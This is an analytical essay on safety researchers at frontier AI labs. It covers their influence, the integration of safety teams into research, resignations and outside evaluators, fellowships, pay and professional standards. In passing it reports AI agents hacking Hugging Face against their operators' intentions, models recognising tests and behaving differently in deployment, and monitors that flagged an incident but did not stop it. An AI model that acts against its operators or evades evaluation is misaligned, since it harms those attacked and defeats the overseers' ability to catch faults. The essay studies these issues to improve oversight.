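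In September California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone unregistered from carrying out the audits the bill covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its support for both on the day the governor signed them, so the announcement can have done little to get them passed.

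There are at least two other explanations for OpenAI's change of position. A spokesperson told Curi that the company's policies ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. This is plausible for California. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to toughen a safety law it had once opposed, after its models had attacked Hugging Face. The attack cannot explain the change in Illinois, where the legislature voted before the attack became known. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make the rules as favourable as possible. A company gains little by opposing a bill that passes 110 to 0. OpenAI could also have supported audits in May without changing its mind, since it could want both audits and a limit on its liability.

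Curi reports less about other companies. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and more than 1,000 people, including employees of several companies, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

### Whose scarcity it is

Many of the researchers in these cases did not work on safety. Curi is describing the machine-learning scientists whom the companies need to build better models, and who are paid the most. Some safety staff also took part. Fearn describes the donors to the Guardrails Alliance as researchers charged with studying AI's risks. But a safety researcher has this kind of bargaining power only if she could also build models for a competitor, or if the people who build them would be angry to see her ignored. An expert in testing models for knowledge of pathogens may have neither advantage.

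Safety researchers whose influence depends on being scarce can lose it if they become easier to replace. Training programmes may produce more researchers, a fall in investment may leave fewer companies bidding for them, or AI may take over more of the research. OpenAI has a senior researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, working on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and a company with such systems would need fewer scientists. Licensed engineers remain protected even when engineers are plentiful because their replacements are bound by the same licensing rules, but no such rules bind the researchers a frontier lab hires.

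Employees who are hard to replace can also use their power for purposes other than safety. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board agreed within days. This showed that staff could overrule the board, but not that they would do so to prevent a dangerous release.

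The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni shows another limit, since their rare skills did not save their jobs. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and the three replied that they had kept to the working norms of the time.

If safety researchers have secure influence, it should be visible in companies' decisions about models as well as politics. Companies would give them early access and enough compute, keep their teams together when money is tight, and sometimes delay a release on their advice. Researchers who object would usually still be employed a year later. If they have influence only because they are scarce, it should instead depend on their market value. Star model-builders would have the most influence and specialist testers the least, and everyone would have less when hiring slowed.

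### Safety as part of all research

Advocates of integration argue that much dangerous behaviour comes from choices researchers make during training, such as which data to use and what to reward. The people who make those choices are well placed to notice problems and can still correct them easily. In the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, for example, the researchers who trained the robot hand also discovered that it had learned to fool the camera.

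A separate safety team tends to see the model later. By then the company may have promised it to customers, and a serious objection means an expensive delay. The team can write a report, but the engineers who could fix the problem answer to a different manager. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the danger that a central team becomes a place "where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on".

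Faster releases make a late check even less useful. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made this point in a memo to staff when the company merged its safety and research teams in July 2026. Chen wrote, as Zeff reported for WIRED, that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. On this argument, a safety researcher gives up some distance from the product but can affect it before the important choices are final.

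Integration can mean that a company keeps its safety specialists but places them among the people who train models, under a shared manager. It can also mean that the company employs no specialists and expects every researcher to handle safety. Chen's memo describes the first version, since OpenAI still has a head of safety systems. The second would leave little of a profession in Wilensky's sense. An advocate could accept that loss, because the public's interest is in safe models, and a separate profession is only one way to achieve them.

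### The example of software security

Software companies once faced a similar choice. In the 1990s, many of them left security to specialists who tested a product shortly before release, and then patched the flaws that attackers found later. In January 2002, after several computer worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates wrote to all employees telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. Microsoft halted work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and searched their code for flaws.

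From 2004 the company required its main product teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle. Engineers had to work out at the design stage how an attacker might get in, avoid using programming functions known to be unsafe, and run tools that scanned the code for common errors. Other companies adopted similar methods. The Next Web points out that many security organisations have moved their analysis closer to engineering and called the change an improvement.

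The comparison only partly supports integration, because Microsoft also kept a central security team. That team assigned an adviser to each product and carried out a final security review before release. Ordinary engineers did much of the daily work, but people outside the product team still judged whether they had done it properly.

Security was also easier to hand over to product teams. A specialist who finds a flaw can often prove it by breaking into the program, so the engineer has little to dispute. Evidence that a model might deceive its operators is usually more ambiguous. Independent researchers can buy most software, attack it and publish what they find, so a careless product team can expect public embarrassment. They can also test a released AI model, but they cannot normally inspect its training or test the versions a company keeps for itself.

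Much of what Microsoft's engineers learned could also go into checklists and scanning tools. The same is true of some AI safety work, such as fixed sets of test questions and filters for dangerous requests, and the case for integration is strong for that work. The case is weaker for the harder task of judging whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep doing so outside them. No tool yet answers that question reliably, and a team that wants to release its model has a motive to settle for a favourable answer.

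### Who owns a shared duty

If everyone is responsible for safety, each person may assume that someone else is dealing with a given danger. Dividing the work by subject creates a similar problem. The Hugging Face attack combined hacking skill with a willingness to act against the operators' intentions. A cyber risk specialist might have judged the skill manageable in a model that obeyed its operators, while an alignment specialist might have thought the disobedience harmless in a model that could do little damage, so somebody has to consider the two together. The Next Web raised this objection when it reported that OpenAI had divided its work on catastrophic risks among existing teams, leaving no single team with an overview of all the risks.

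OpenAI disputes that account. A spokesperson said that the leaders responsible for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. That does make one person responsible for the duty, but according to Zeff, Jain was to report to a vice president in charge of both research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* cites critics who think a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. An executive responsible for both can settle a disagreement quickly, perhaps before anyone more senior hears of it.

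Defenders of integration can point to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which announced that new safeguards were guiding the pace of the company's work. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. Restraint was therefore still possible after the merger. But the announcement came within weeks of a very public failure, when any structure might have produced some caution.

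If integration works as Chen hopes, staff should find more dangers during training and fewer just before or after a release, and research leaders should sometimes hold back their own models. A researcher who finds a serious fault in a model should be as likely to be promoted as a colleague who makes it more capable, and the company should be able to name the person who accepted each major risk. If nobody is really responsible for safety, outsiders and accidents will reveal the problems first, and no one will be able to say who decided that the model was safe enough.

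Closing a safety team is therefore ambiguous evidence. It counts against the claim that safety researchers have secure influence, but a sincere advocate of integration might also do it. Better evidence is whether the team's members still work on safety, whether they now see models earlier, and whether any of them can take an objection to someone who is not responsible for shipping the model.

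## Two criticisms of how the companies employ safety researchers

Several people who worked on safety at frontier labs have left because they thought the companies could not be careful enough. Critics make two main complaints. The first is that safety staff lack independence, because the managers who control what a safety team can do are also responsible for the company's growth. The second is that authority must sit outside the companies, because even well-meaning managers would give in to competitive pressure. Some critics who make the second complaint go further and argue that safety staff make matters worse, because their presence makes a dangerous race look responsible.

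### Jobs without independence

Managers who answer for revenue and launch dates decide how much compute a safety team gets, who works on it and which models it can access. The team needs all of these to reach a sound judgement, so managers can weaken an unwelcome line of research by withholding them, without overruling anyone. They have a reason to do so when caution would cost the company money or let a rival overtake it. On this view, a safety researcher is free to follow the evidence only as long as her conclusions do little harm to the company's business.

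Compute is the clearest example. After Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI saying that his safety team had been "struggling for compute", Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that compute is the company's main expense. Any share promised to safety staff therefore leaves less for the product. The chief executive's attitude matters too. Sam Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much "traditional A.I.-safety stuff". *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, published by The Decoder, treats this remark as the most telling account yet of why so many researchers left. The remark isn't evidence about any particular decision, but it is awkward for a safety team to hear from the head of the company that funds it.

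A researcher can want more independence without having a grievance. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to work on problems that cut across the whole industry, to have "more freedom to publish" and to be more independent. He still considered OpenAI an exciting place to do many kinds of work.

People have also left companies other than OpenAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who resigned publicly from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The reasons for leaving varied, so the resignations are better evidence of unease across the industry than of any single cause.

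### David Robinson's case against trial and error

The fullest criticism from a recent insider came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led transparency work on the safety team. By his own account, summarised in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. Much of what outsiders knew about OpenAI's precautions came from documents he had worked on.

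Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He accepted that OpenAI had "thrived" this way, but the method relies on failures to show what needs fixing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his warning that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale is growing "as systems get more capable", so one may eventually be too large to fix afterwards.

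His main example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he added that OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm, but nothing stopped the model automatically, and two and a half hours passed before a person ended the training run. He also noted that Anthropic had admitted to switching off its guardrails through a configuration error.

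Trial and error also works only if developers notice the errors. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse". He warned that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently once people are using them. A developer could then miss the same fault repeatedly.

Robinson wrote that at OpenAI he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without a collapse. OpenAI may have employed such people without his meeting them. But he led the drafting of its safety framework, so he would probably have met anyone with that background who had a real part in planning for catastrophes.

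Robinson wanted frontier labs to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his central point: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." The Chinese account adds that he wanted companies to develop the science needed to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching before they build much more capable systems.

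If three redundant safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million. If a single cause can defeat all of them, the figure may be closer to one in a hundred. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. A model that can detect when it is being tested might produce one, because it could defeat several layers of testing at once.

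For that reason, methods from nuclear power and aviation should help more with containing a model than with judging what it is trying to do. A reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument reading passes a set limit, and a similar device on the training run would have saved most of those two and a half hours. But neither industry has had to inspect a machine that behaves better when it detects that it is being inspected, so Robinson's demand for new science is as important as his better-known comparison with nuclear plants.

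He had thought about staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that stronger incentives for safety from outside the company were a large part of the answer. This complaint differs slightly from the one about budgets, because constant launches can hold back a safety team even if managers don't deliberately underfund it.

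OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," he said. He listed tighter security in research and testing, training models to do tasks responsibly, more work with external evaluators, and monitoring that catches worrying behaviour earlier. Some evidence supported him, as OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a new Astra model that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. But most of the measures he listed repair weaknesses that recent incidents had exposed, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising, and none involves hiring the kind of people Robinson had found missing.

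Defenders of the companies can also reply more generally that managers set the budgets of nearly all employed professionals, including hospital doctors, and nobody concludes from this that the doctors' diagnoses are worthless. They can add that a company has selfish reasons to find dangers early, since accidents bring lawsuits and drive customers away. This reply is persuasive for everyday faults but weaker for catastrophes, because most of the harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect, because a hospital cannot take away a doctor's licence.

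A safety researcher can also gain power at the top of a company. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation and a committee with final approval over safety decisions. Robinson's essay quoted him as warning of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. But Christiano has this power as a director, and the staff who test the models do not have it.

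### The case for authority outside the companies

In September 2026 Joe Benton and Josh Engels told NBC News why they had left Anthropic and Google for METR, an external evaluator. Both had raised concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, set out his own reasoning, which comes down to four steps:

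1. "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", because falling behind costs too much.
2. The problem does not belong to one badly run company, so a better safety team or a more careful chief executive cannot solve it alone.
3. The companies are imposing the risk on society as a whole.
4. People who do not work for any of the competitors must therefore be able to examine them and hold them to account.

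The second step is the important one, and Benton was well placed to take it because he had worked at Anthropic, which safety researchers had helped to found. Yet he thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, giving every lab Anthropic's managers would not be enough to prevent such incidents.

Benton wrote his essay sooner than planned because of another resignation that week. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

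According to *Joe Benton Quits Anthropic Safety Team* (Mehta, 2026), Benton wants greater transparency, incident reporting, minimum safety standards and independent evaluations. Transparency and incident reporting would let the public learn of a danger without waiting for somebody to resign. Minimum standards would bind all companies, so a careful one would lose less ground to careless competitors. Independent evaluations would replace a company's assessment of its own work.

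METR can supply evaluations, but it cannot stop a release. Benton and Engels gained independence by moving there, but they lost an employee's access and gained no power over a company's decisions. Full outside authority needs a law, or at least a contract that a company cannot cancel when it becomes inconvenient. At the end of September, AI executives met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge that included internal controls and outside analysts. They offered it as an alternative to government rules, which Trump opposes. The industry's planned standards body would be independent of any single company, but not necessarily of the industry.

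Even without formal authority, outsiders can publish findings that might embarrass an employer. In November, an outside group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with calls for a slowdown by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The best reply to Benton is that outsiders cannot judge anything they have no access to. Even for the Hugging Face attack, METR worked with Korbak, its technical contact inside OpenAI. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to invite the evaluator back or limit it to testing models that are already on sale. An evaluator that needs another invitation has a motive to be tactful, much as an employee does. The auditors that Illinois now requires have a similar problem because the developer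 hires them.

A regulator can solve part of this problem, as in US nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, where they can go wherever they choose. The government pays them and reassigns them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. These inspectors have both access and independence because the plant's owner cannot legally refuse them.

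Aviation, Robinson's other model, is a less reassuring example. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that some of these employees had felt undue pressure from Boeing. A regulator without enough experts ends up relying on those at the firms it regulates. In AI, most people with the necessary experience work for a frontier lab, so moves like Benton's and Engels's matter beyond the two posts they fill.

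### Do safety staff lend legitimacy to the race?

A stronger version of the case for outside authority holds that safety staff inside the companies are part of the problem. Critics use the term "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for safety work that makes a company look more careful than it is. The researchers may be sincere, but critics argue that lawmakers, customers and new recruits see respected people working on safety and conclude that the danger is under control. If those researchers cannot stop a dangerous release, they may do more to weaken opposition to the AI race than to make the race safer.

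When William Saunders worked at OpenAI, he sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He might have joined the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from being the only one with an atomic bomb, and then watched the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki knowing that he had played a small part in it. The comparison is apt because nearly all the scientists kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered, when the original reason for building it was gone.

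Safety researchers may also have neglected other ways to reduce the danger. In *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024), a member of the online forum LessWrong, complained that people who feared AI had spent a decade trying to stop others from building dangerous systems by doing AI research themselves. In robo's view, they thought it "gauche" to ask governments for a ban, so they were unprepared when the public turned out to be receptive to regulation. robo offered this as a gut feeling, but it does identify a loss that cannot be seen in a safety team's results, namely whatever its members would have done elsewhere.

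It is hard to measure how much reassurance a safety team provides. A launch report like those Robinson oversaw may reassure a customer, but critics can also learn from it about risks that the company could have kept quiet. Prestigious safety jobs lend a company credibility, but they may also give researchers the standing to criticise it after they leave. Newspapers covered the warnings of Robinson and Benton largely because both men had been insiders.

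The strongest objection to the conclusion that safety staff should leave is that the companies would still have their chips, customers and model-builders. If the most worried people all left at once, less worried people would take over the testing, or nobody would, and outside evaluators would lose the contacts inside the companies who answer their questions.

OpenAI came fairly close to trying this experiment in 2024. Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May, and Fortune (2024) named eight people who left after them, including the co-founder John Schulman. A former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the departures had decimated the company's AGI safety researchers. OpenAI kept releasing models, so the departures did not halt the race. Robinson stayed and led the drafting of the safety framework that was in force when he resigned two years later. His career supports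 the objection up to a point, since someone less concerned might have written weaker rules, but he too came to think that staying was not enough.

The objection is strongest against a mass departure, but few people face that choice. When one researcher leaves, the company loses only the difference between her and her replacement, while an outside body may gain someone it could not have trained itself. Benton's move is therefore compatible with other people staying, and METR's work partly depends on some of them staying. Someone who fully accepts the safety-washing charge must also claim that the companies would face so much more resistance without their safety teams that the public would be safer overall, and there is little evidence for that so far.

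### What the critics should expect to see

Both criticisms imply predictions about how companies will behave, and either could turn out to be wrong. The stronger version of the argument for outside authority has its own row in the table because it implies a further prediction.

| Claim | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff lack independence | Teams lose compute, posts or access after unwelcome findings, or when a rival pulls ahead | Teams keep their resources after a finding that cost the company a launch |
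| Authority must sit outside | Similar lapses at companies with different cultures, and serious faults that come to light through outsiders, leaks or accidents | One company stays clearly more careful for years while keeping up with its rivals |
| Authority must sit outside (stronger form): safety staff lend legitimacy | Companies cite their safety teams when they resist binding rules, and release models at the same pace whether those teams grow or leave | Companies become visibly more reckless when their safety staff go |

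OpenAI's cancellation of the Astra launch is a weak test of either criticism because it followed the Hugging Face attack. The critics would find it much harder to explain a company that held back a model on its safety team's advice in a year without a major incident, when a competitor was about to overtake it.

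## Recruitment, training, pay and standards

In late 2026, newcomers can start in safety research without a doctorate, a licence or any machine learning experience, but they usually need a finished research project and a reference from someone other safety researchers trust. A good reference serves much the same purpose as a degree or an examination in older professions, and few people can write one.

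### The routes in

The oldest route is a doctorate in machine learning. It takes about five years, and employers well outside AI safety recognise it. University examiners decide whether the student has earned it, and they don't need to have any connection with the company that later hires her. A doctorate shows that she can do machine-learning research, but not necessarily that she can judge whether a model is dangerous.

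A mentored fellowship is a quicker form of training. The largest is MATS, a non-profit programme based in Berkeley and London that has trained more than 500 researchers since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS* (2026). Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The summer cohort grew from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in 2025 to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. MATS added an autumn intake in 2026, making three a year.

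MATS has put its acceptance rate at about 4–7%, which for a cohort of 98 would mean between 1,400 and 2,450 applicants. MATS says that applicants for the programme starting in January 2027 wrote two long answers and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. On the experimental research track, those who advanced then took a coding test of three to five hours and an assessment of "research taste", the ability to choose problems worth working on. In the last stage, mentors interviewed the applicants they preferred, and a matching process combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

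The early tests are standardised, but the mentors' choices are personal. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to approaching doctoral supervisors. According to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant in 2024 had a choice of 40 mentors, interviewed with twelve and received offers from five, then took a different opportunity. Pranjal Garg, by contrast, wrote in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* in December 2026 that several months of applications in AI safety had mostly failed. He described applying as reading one mentor's page after another.

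The companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and the company says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It does not require a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience of machine learning, and has taken physicists and mathematicians. On 6 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship whose priorities include ethics and privacy as well as severe misuse. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement came hours after The New Yorker had reported on OpenAI's dissolved safety teams. The timing may be a coincidence, since a five-month programme takes more than a few hours to plan, but OpenAI was offering to support outside safety researchers while being criticised for its treatment of its own staff.

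| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | About 21 weeks |
| Weekly stipend | $1,600, plus housing and meals | $3,850 | $3,850 |
| Compute | $24,000 in all | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Afterwards | Possible extension of 6 to 12 months | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | First cohort finishes in February 2027 |

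Anthropic and OpenAI both pay their fellows $3,850 a week, a rate of about $200,000 a year. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for students, gives Anthropic's terms, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* gives OpenAI's stipend. An Anthropic fellow receives in four months roughly what the average team received in a year under the 2015 grant programme that Musk financed.

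Fellows at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly work without the internal access that is the main argument for taking a safety job at a frontier lab. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its public models but cannot use its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Anthropic's fellows rely mainly on open models and public interfaces. Fellows therefore learn to do research that an outsider could do, while their mentors assess whether they would be worth hiring.

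Some of this research has been good. Anthropic's fellows helped discover "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. For example, if a model trained to prefer owls generates sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls, provided both started from the same base model. Another fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. So a fellowship can bring a newcomer close to decisions about real products, even if she never sees the systems behind them.

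### What the placement figures mean

MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished its programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. An earlier figure for those who finished before 2025 was 80%. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, that earlier group included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and similar places. This count doesn't separate people at companies that build the models from people at organisations that check them, which is the distinction that matters most here.

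Over 35% of Anthropic's fellows have joined the company to work full time on safety. Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, a copy of the company's listing, puts the figure for the first cohort at over 40%. If 35% of all 200 fellows joined, the programme would have brought in about 70 people in less than two years. The four months also serve as a job interview for fellows who want to stay, since Anthropic doesn't guarantee anyone an offer.

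These are high rates for any training scheme, but they do not show how much the training achieved, because a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Accounts of particular cases are better evidence. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one former fellow said that Apollo Research, now a well-known evaluator, would not exist without MATS. The founder of another organisation, Timaeus, thought that its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Both judgements come from people who liked the programme, though the second reads like an honest attempt at an estimate.

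Of more than 600 participants and alumni from nine fellowship programmes in AI safety and governance, about a fifth had done at least one other. This may be because each programme teaches something different. It may also be because one fellowship is often not enough to get a job, which would mean the field is training people faster than it can employ them.

### Who pays for the training

The companies pay for their own fellowships, while MATS depends on donors, especially Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation recommended two grants worth $2,321,550 for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, has described the programme as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that rate, a cohort of 120 would cost nearly $5 million.

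Some of the donors have ties to the companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also donates to MATS. These ties matter even if neither man interferes. Unlike the university-based professions that Freidson described, AI safety has many teachers who are on a frontier lab's payroll, and much of the remaining money comes from a few people who have invested in one.

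Even so, one part of MATS resembles a professional examination. Fellows who want a 6-to-12-month extension need their mentor's endorsement, and their work also goes through double-blind review. About 80% of applicants succeed, so the test is not severe, but colleagues are judging the fellows' competence and no employer controls that judgement.

### From a fellowship to a post

Hiring managers at AI safety organisations, interviewed in late 2025, said the strongest evidence about a candidate is having worked with her, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and they value a few months of direct observation above credentials and even publications. Fellowships matter so much to employers because they allow this observation. Some managers wanted fellowships to last longer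 than three months, saying it is hard to tell in that time whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

The managers said they were cautious because few senior researchers have time to supervise, and hiring the wrong beginner wastes some of that time, their organisation's scarcest resource. Organisations therefore prefer people who already need little supervision. Many talented juniors compete for few posts, while the same organisations complain that they cannot find enough senior staff.

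Hiring through acquaintances harms safety as well as applicants. It works best for people who already know others in the field, and less well for a reactor engineer or an air-accident investigator whose references are unfamiliar to a machine-learning team. This may partly explain why David Robinson never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in aviation or nuclear safety. Some programmes have begun to recruit more widely. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency, which is a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and a separate fellowship for senior security professionals.

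Companies also fill some safety posts internally. Often one researcher invents a way to reduce harmful answers and someone else puts it into the product. The second job requires experience with very large production codebases and the ability to change one aspect of a model's behaviour without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly give this job to engineers they already employ, who may do important safety work without having passed through the field's fellowships, read its literature or thought of themselves as safety researchers.

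Fellowships such as MATS and Anthropic's are a recognised way into AI safety research, and the route is much clearer than it was in 2022. Employers know these programmes and act on mentors' reports. But the route is optional, and a company can still put someone with no relevant training in charge of a dangerous model's safeguards.

### Pay and titles

Senior safety jobs at frontier AI companies can pay very well. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Because the post is senior, its salary is not a guide to what junior testers earn.

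It is more revealing to compare safety researchers with people of similar seniority at the same company who work on making models more capable. Base salary is only part of this comparison, because shares can be worth far more when a company's value is rising fast. The largest pay packages of 2025 went to people who build models. A top researcher who chooses safety may therefore give up a very large sum, even if less senior colleagues earn about the same in either kind of work.

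Shares also affect independence. A researcher with a large holding loses money if her findings delay a launch and the company's value falls. If she later applies to a government institute or an external evaluator, they may worry about the shares she still owns. Doctors and engineers can also hold shares in their employers, but a safety researcher must often judge whether her employer's most valuable product is fit to sell.

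Job titles do little to mark safety researchers as a separate occupation. Anthropic and OpenAI both use "member of technical staff" for many employees, whether they study deception or speed up training. The shared title makes it harder to dismiss a safety specialist as a lesser kind of engineer, and she can change teams without starting again. But other safety researchers have no special say in who holds the title, and a manager can move someone out of safety work without changing hers.

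### The move towards testing

Recent vacancies tend to involve testing models. The operator of a website that tracks jobs in the field has seen rapid growth in jobs in model evaluation, red-teaming and preparedness, at both companies and government institutes. Employers want people who can test whether a model helps with dangerous tasks, or what an autonomous agent does when it can run commands on a computer. The operator also warns that job-seekers who search only for "AI safety engineer" would miss 90% of the market. That figure is the impression of someone with a job tracker to promote, but the advice fits the way the work has divided. Some people now build the software that runs tests at scale, some attack models before release, and others deal with misuse or compliance.

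Training has not always matched this demand. In an earlier MATS intake, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability and 18% on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. A training programme need not copy the job market, since vacancies reflect current problems and interpretability may matter more later, but the mismatch can determine whether a fellow finds a job.

A profession can be strong even when its members specialise. Surgeons and psychiatrists do very different work, but all first qualified as doctors. A red-teamer and a compliance officer at a frontier lab may have no training in common, and so no shared standard to appeal to when they disagree about whether a model is ready for release.

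Wilensky's point about knowledge that is too easy to program also applies to this shift, because companies can hand routine testing to an AI system. The hiring managers expected demand to fall for junior technical work within two to five years, and to rise for research taste, judgement and the ability to direct AI agents. They also found that senior engineers get better results from AI tools, because juniors tend to accept bad code without noticing. If they are right, the remaining work will look more professional, since it will depend on judgement that is hard to write down. It will also be harder to learn, because people usually acquire such judgement by doing the junior work first.

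### Moving between employers

A safety researcher can now change employers several times without leaving the field. Wang and Balesni moved to OpenAI from organisations that test models, and Benton moved the other way, from Anthropic to METR.

*#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of staff turnover, found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The analysis does not separate safety staff from other employees, and it predates the dismissals and resignations of autumn 2026. Its figures are consistent with people preferring Anthropic's attitude to safety, but also with their expecting its shares to rise faster.

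Researchers who move between AI companies and outside evaluators spread methods and give evaluators staff who know how a company works. Their movement also creates a conflict of interest. Someone testing OpenAI's models for an outside body may hope to work at OpenAI next year, and so has a reason not to make enemies there. Financial auditing partly addresses this problem with a waiting period. In the United States, an accounting firm generally may not audit a public company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit at the firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be easy to write, but it would hurt a field with so few experienced people, several of whom learned what they know by moving between companies and evaluators.

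A small community that relies heavily on references can discipline its members only by no longer recommending them. This can punish a researcher who fakes results, but it can just as easily punish one who embarrassed a popular colleague or a major employer. She would get no written charge and no appeal.

### Codes, associations and qualifications

Safety researchers at frontier labs do not need a licence, and no professional body can bar them from the work. They may choose to adopt a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computer scientists, tells its members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. Its heaviest penalty is expulsion. An expelled researcher could keep working, unlike an engineer who loses her licence and can no longer approve a bridge.

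The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, brings together researchers from inside and outside companies. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, awarded by examination, for people who work in law and compliance. Companies may value the certificate when hiring such staff, but it is not meant to show that the holder can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Measured against Wilensky's sequence, the occupation has full-time work, training, the beginnings of an association and several codes of ethics, none of them binding.

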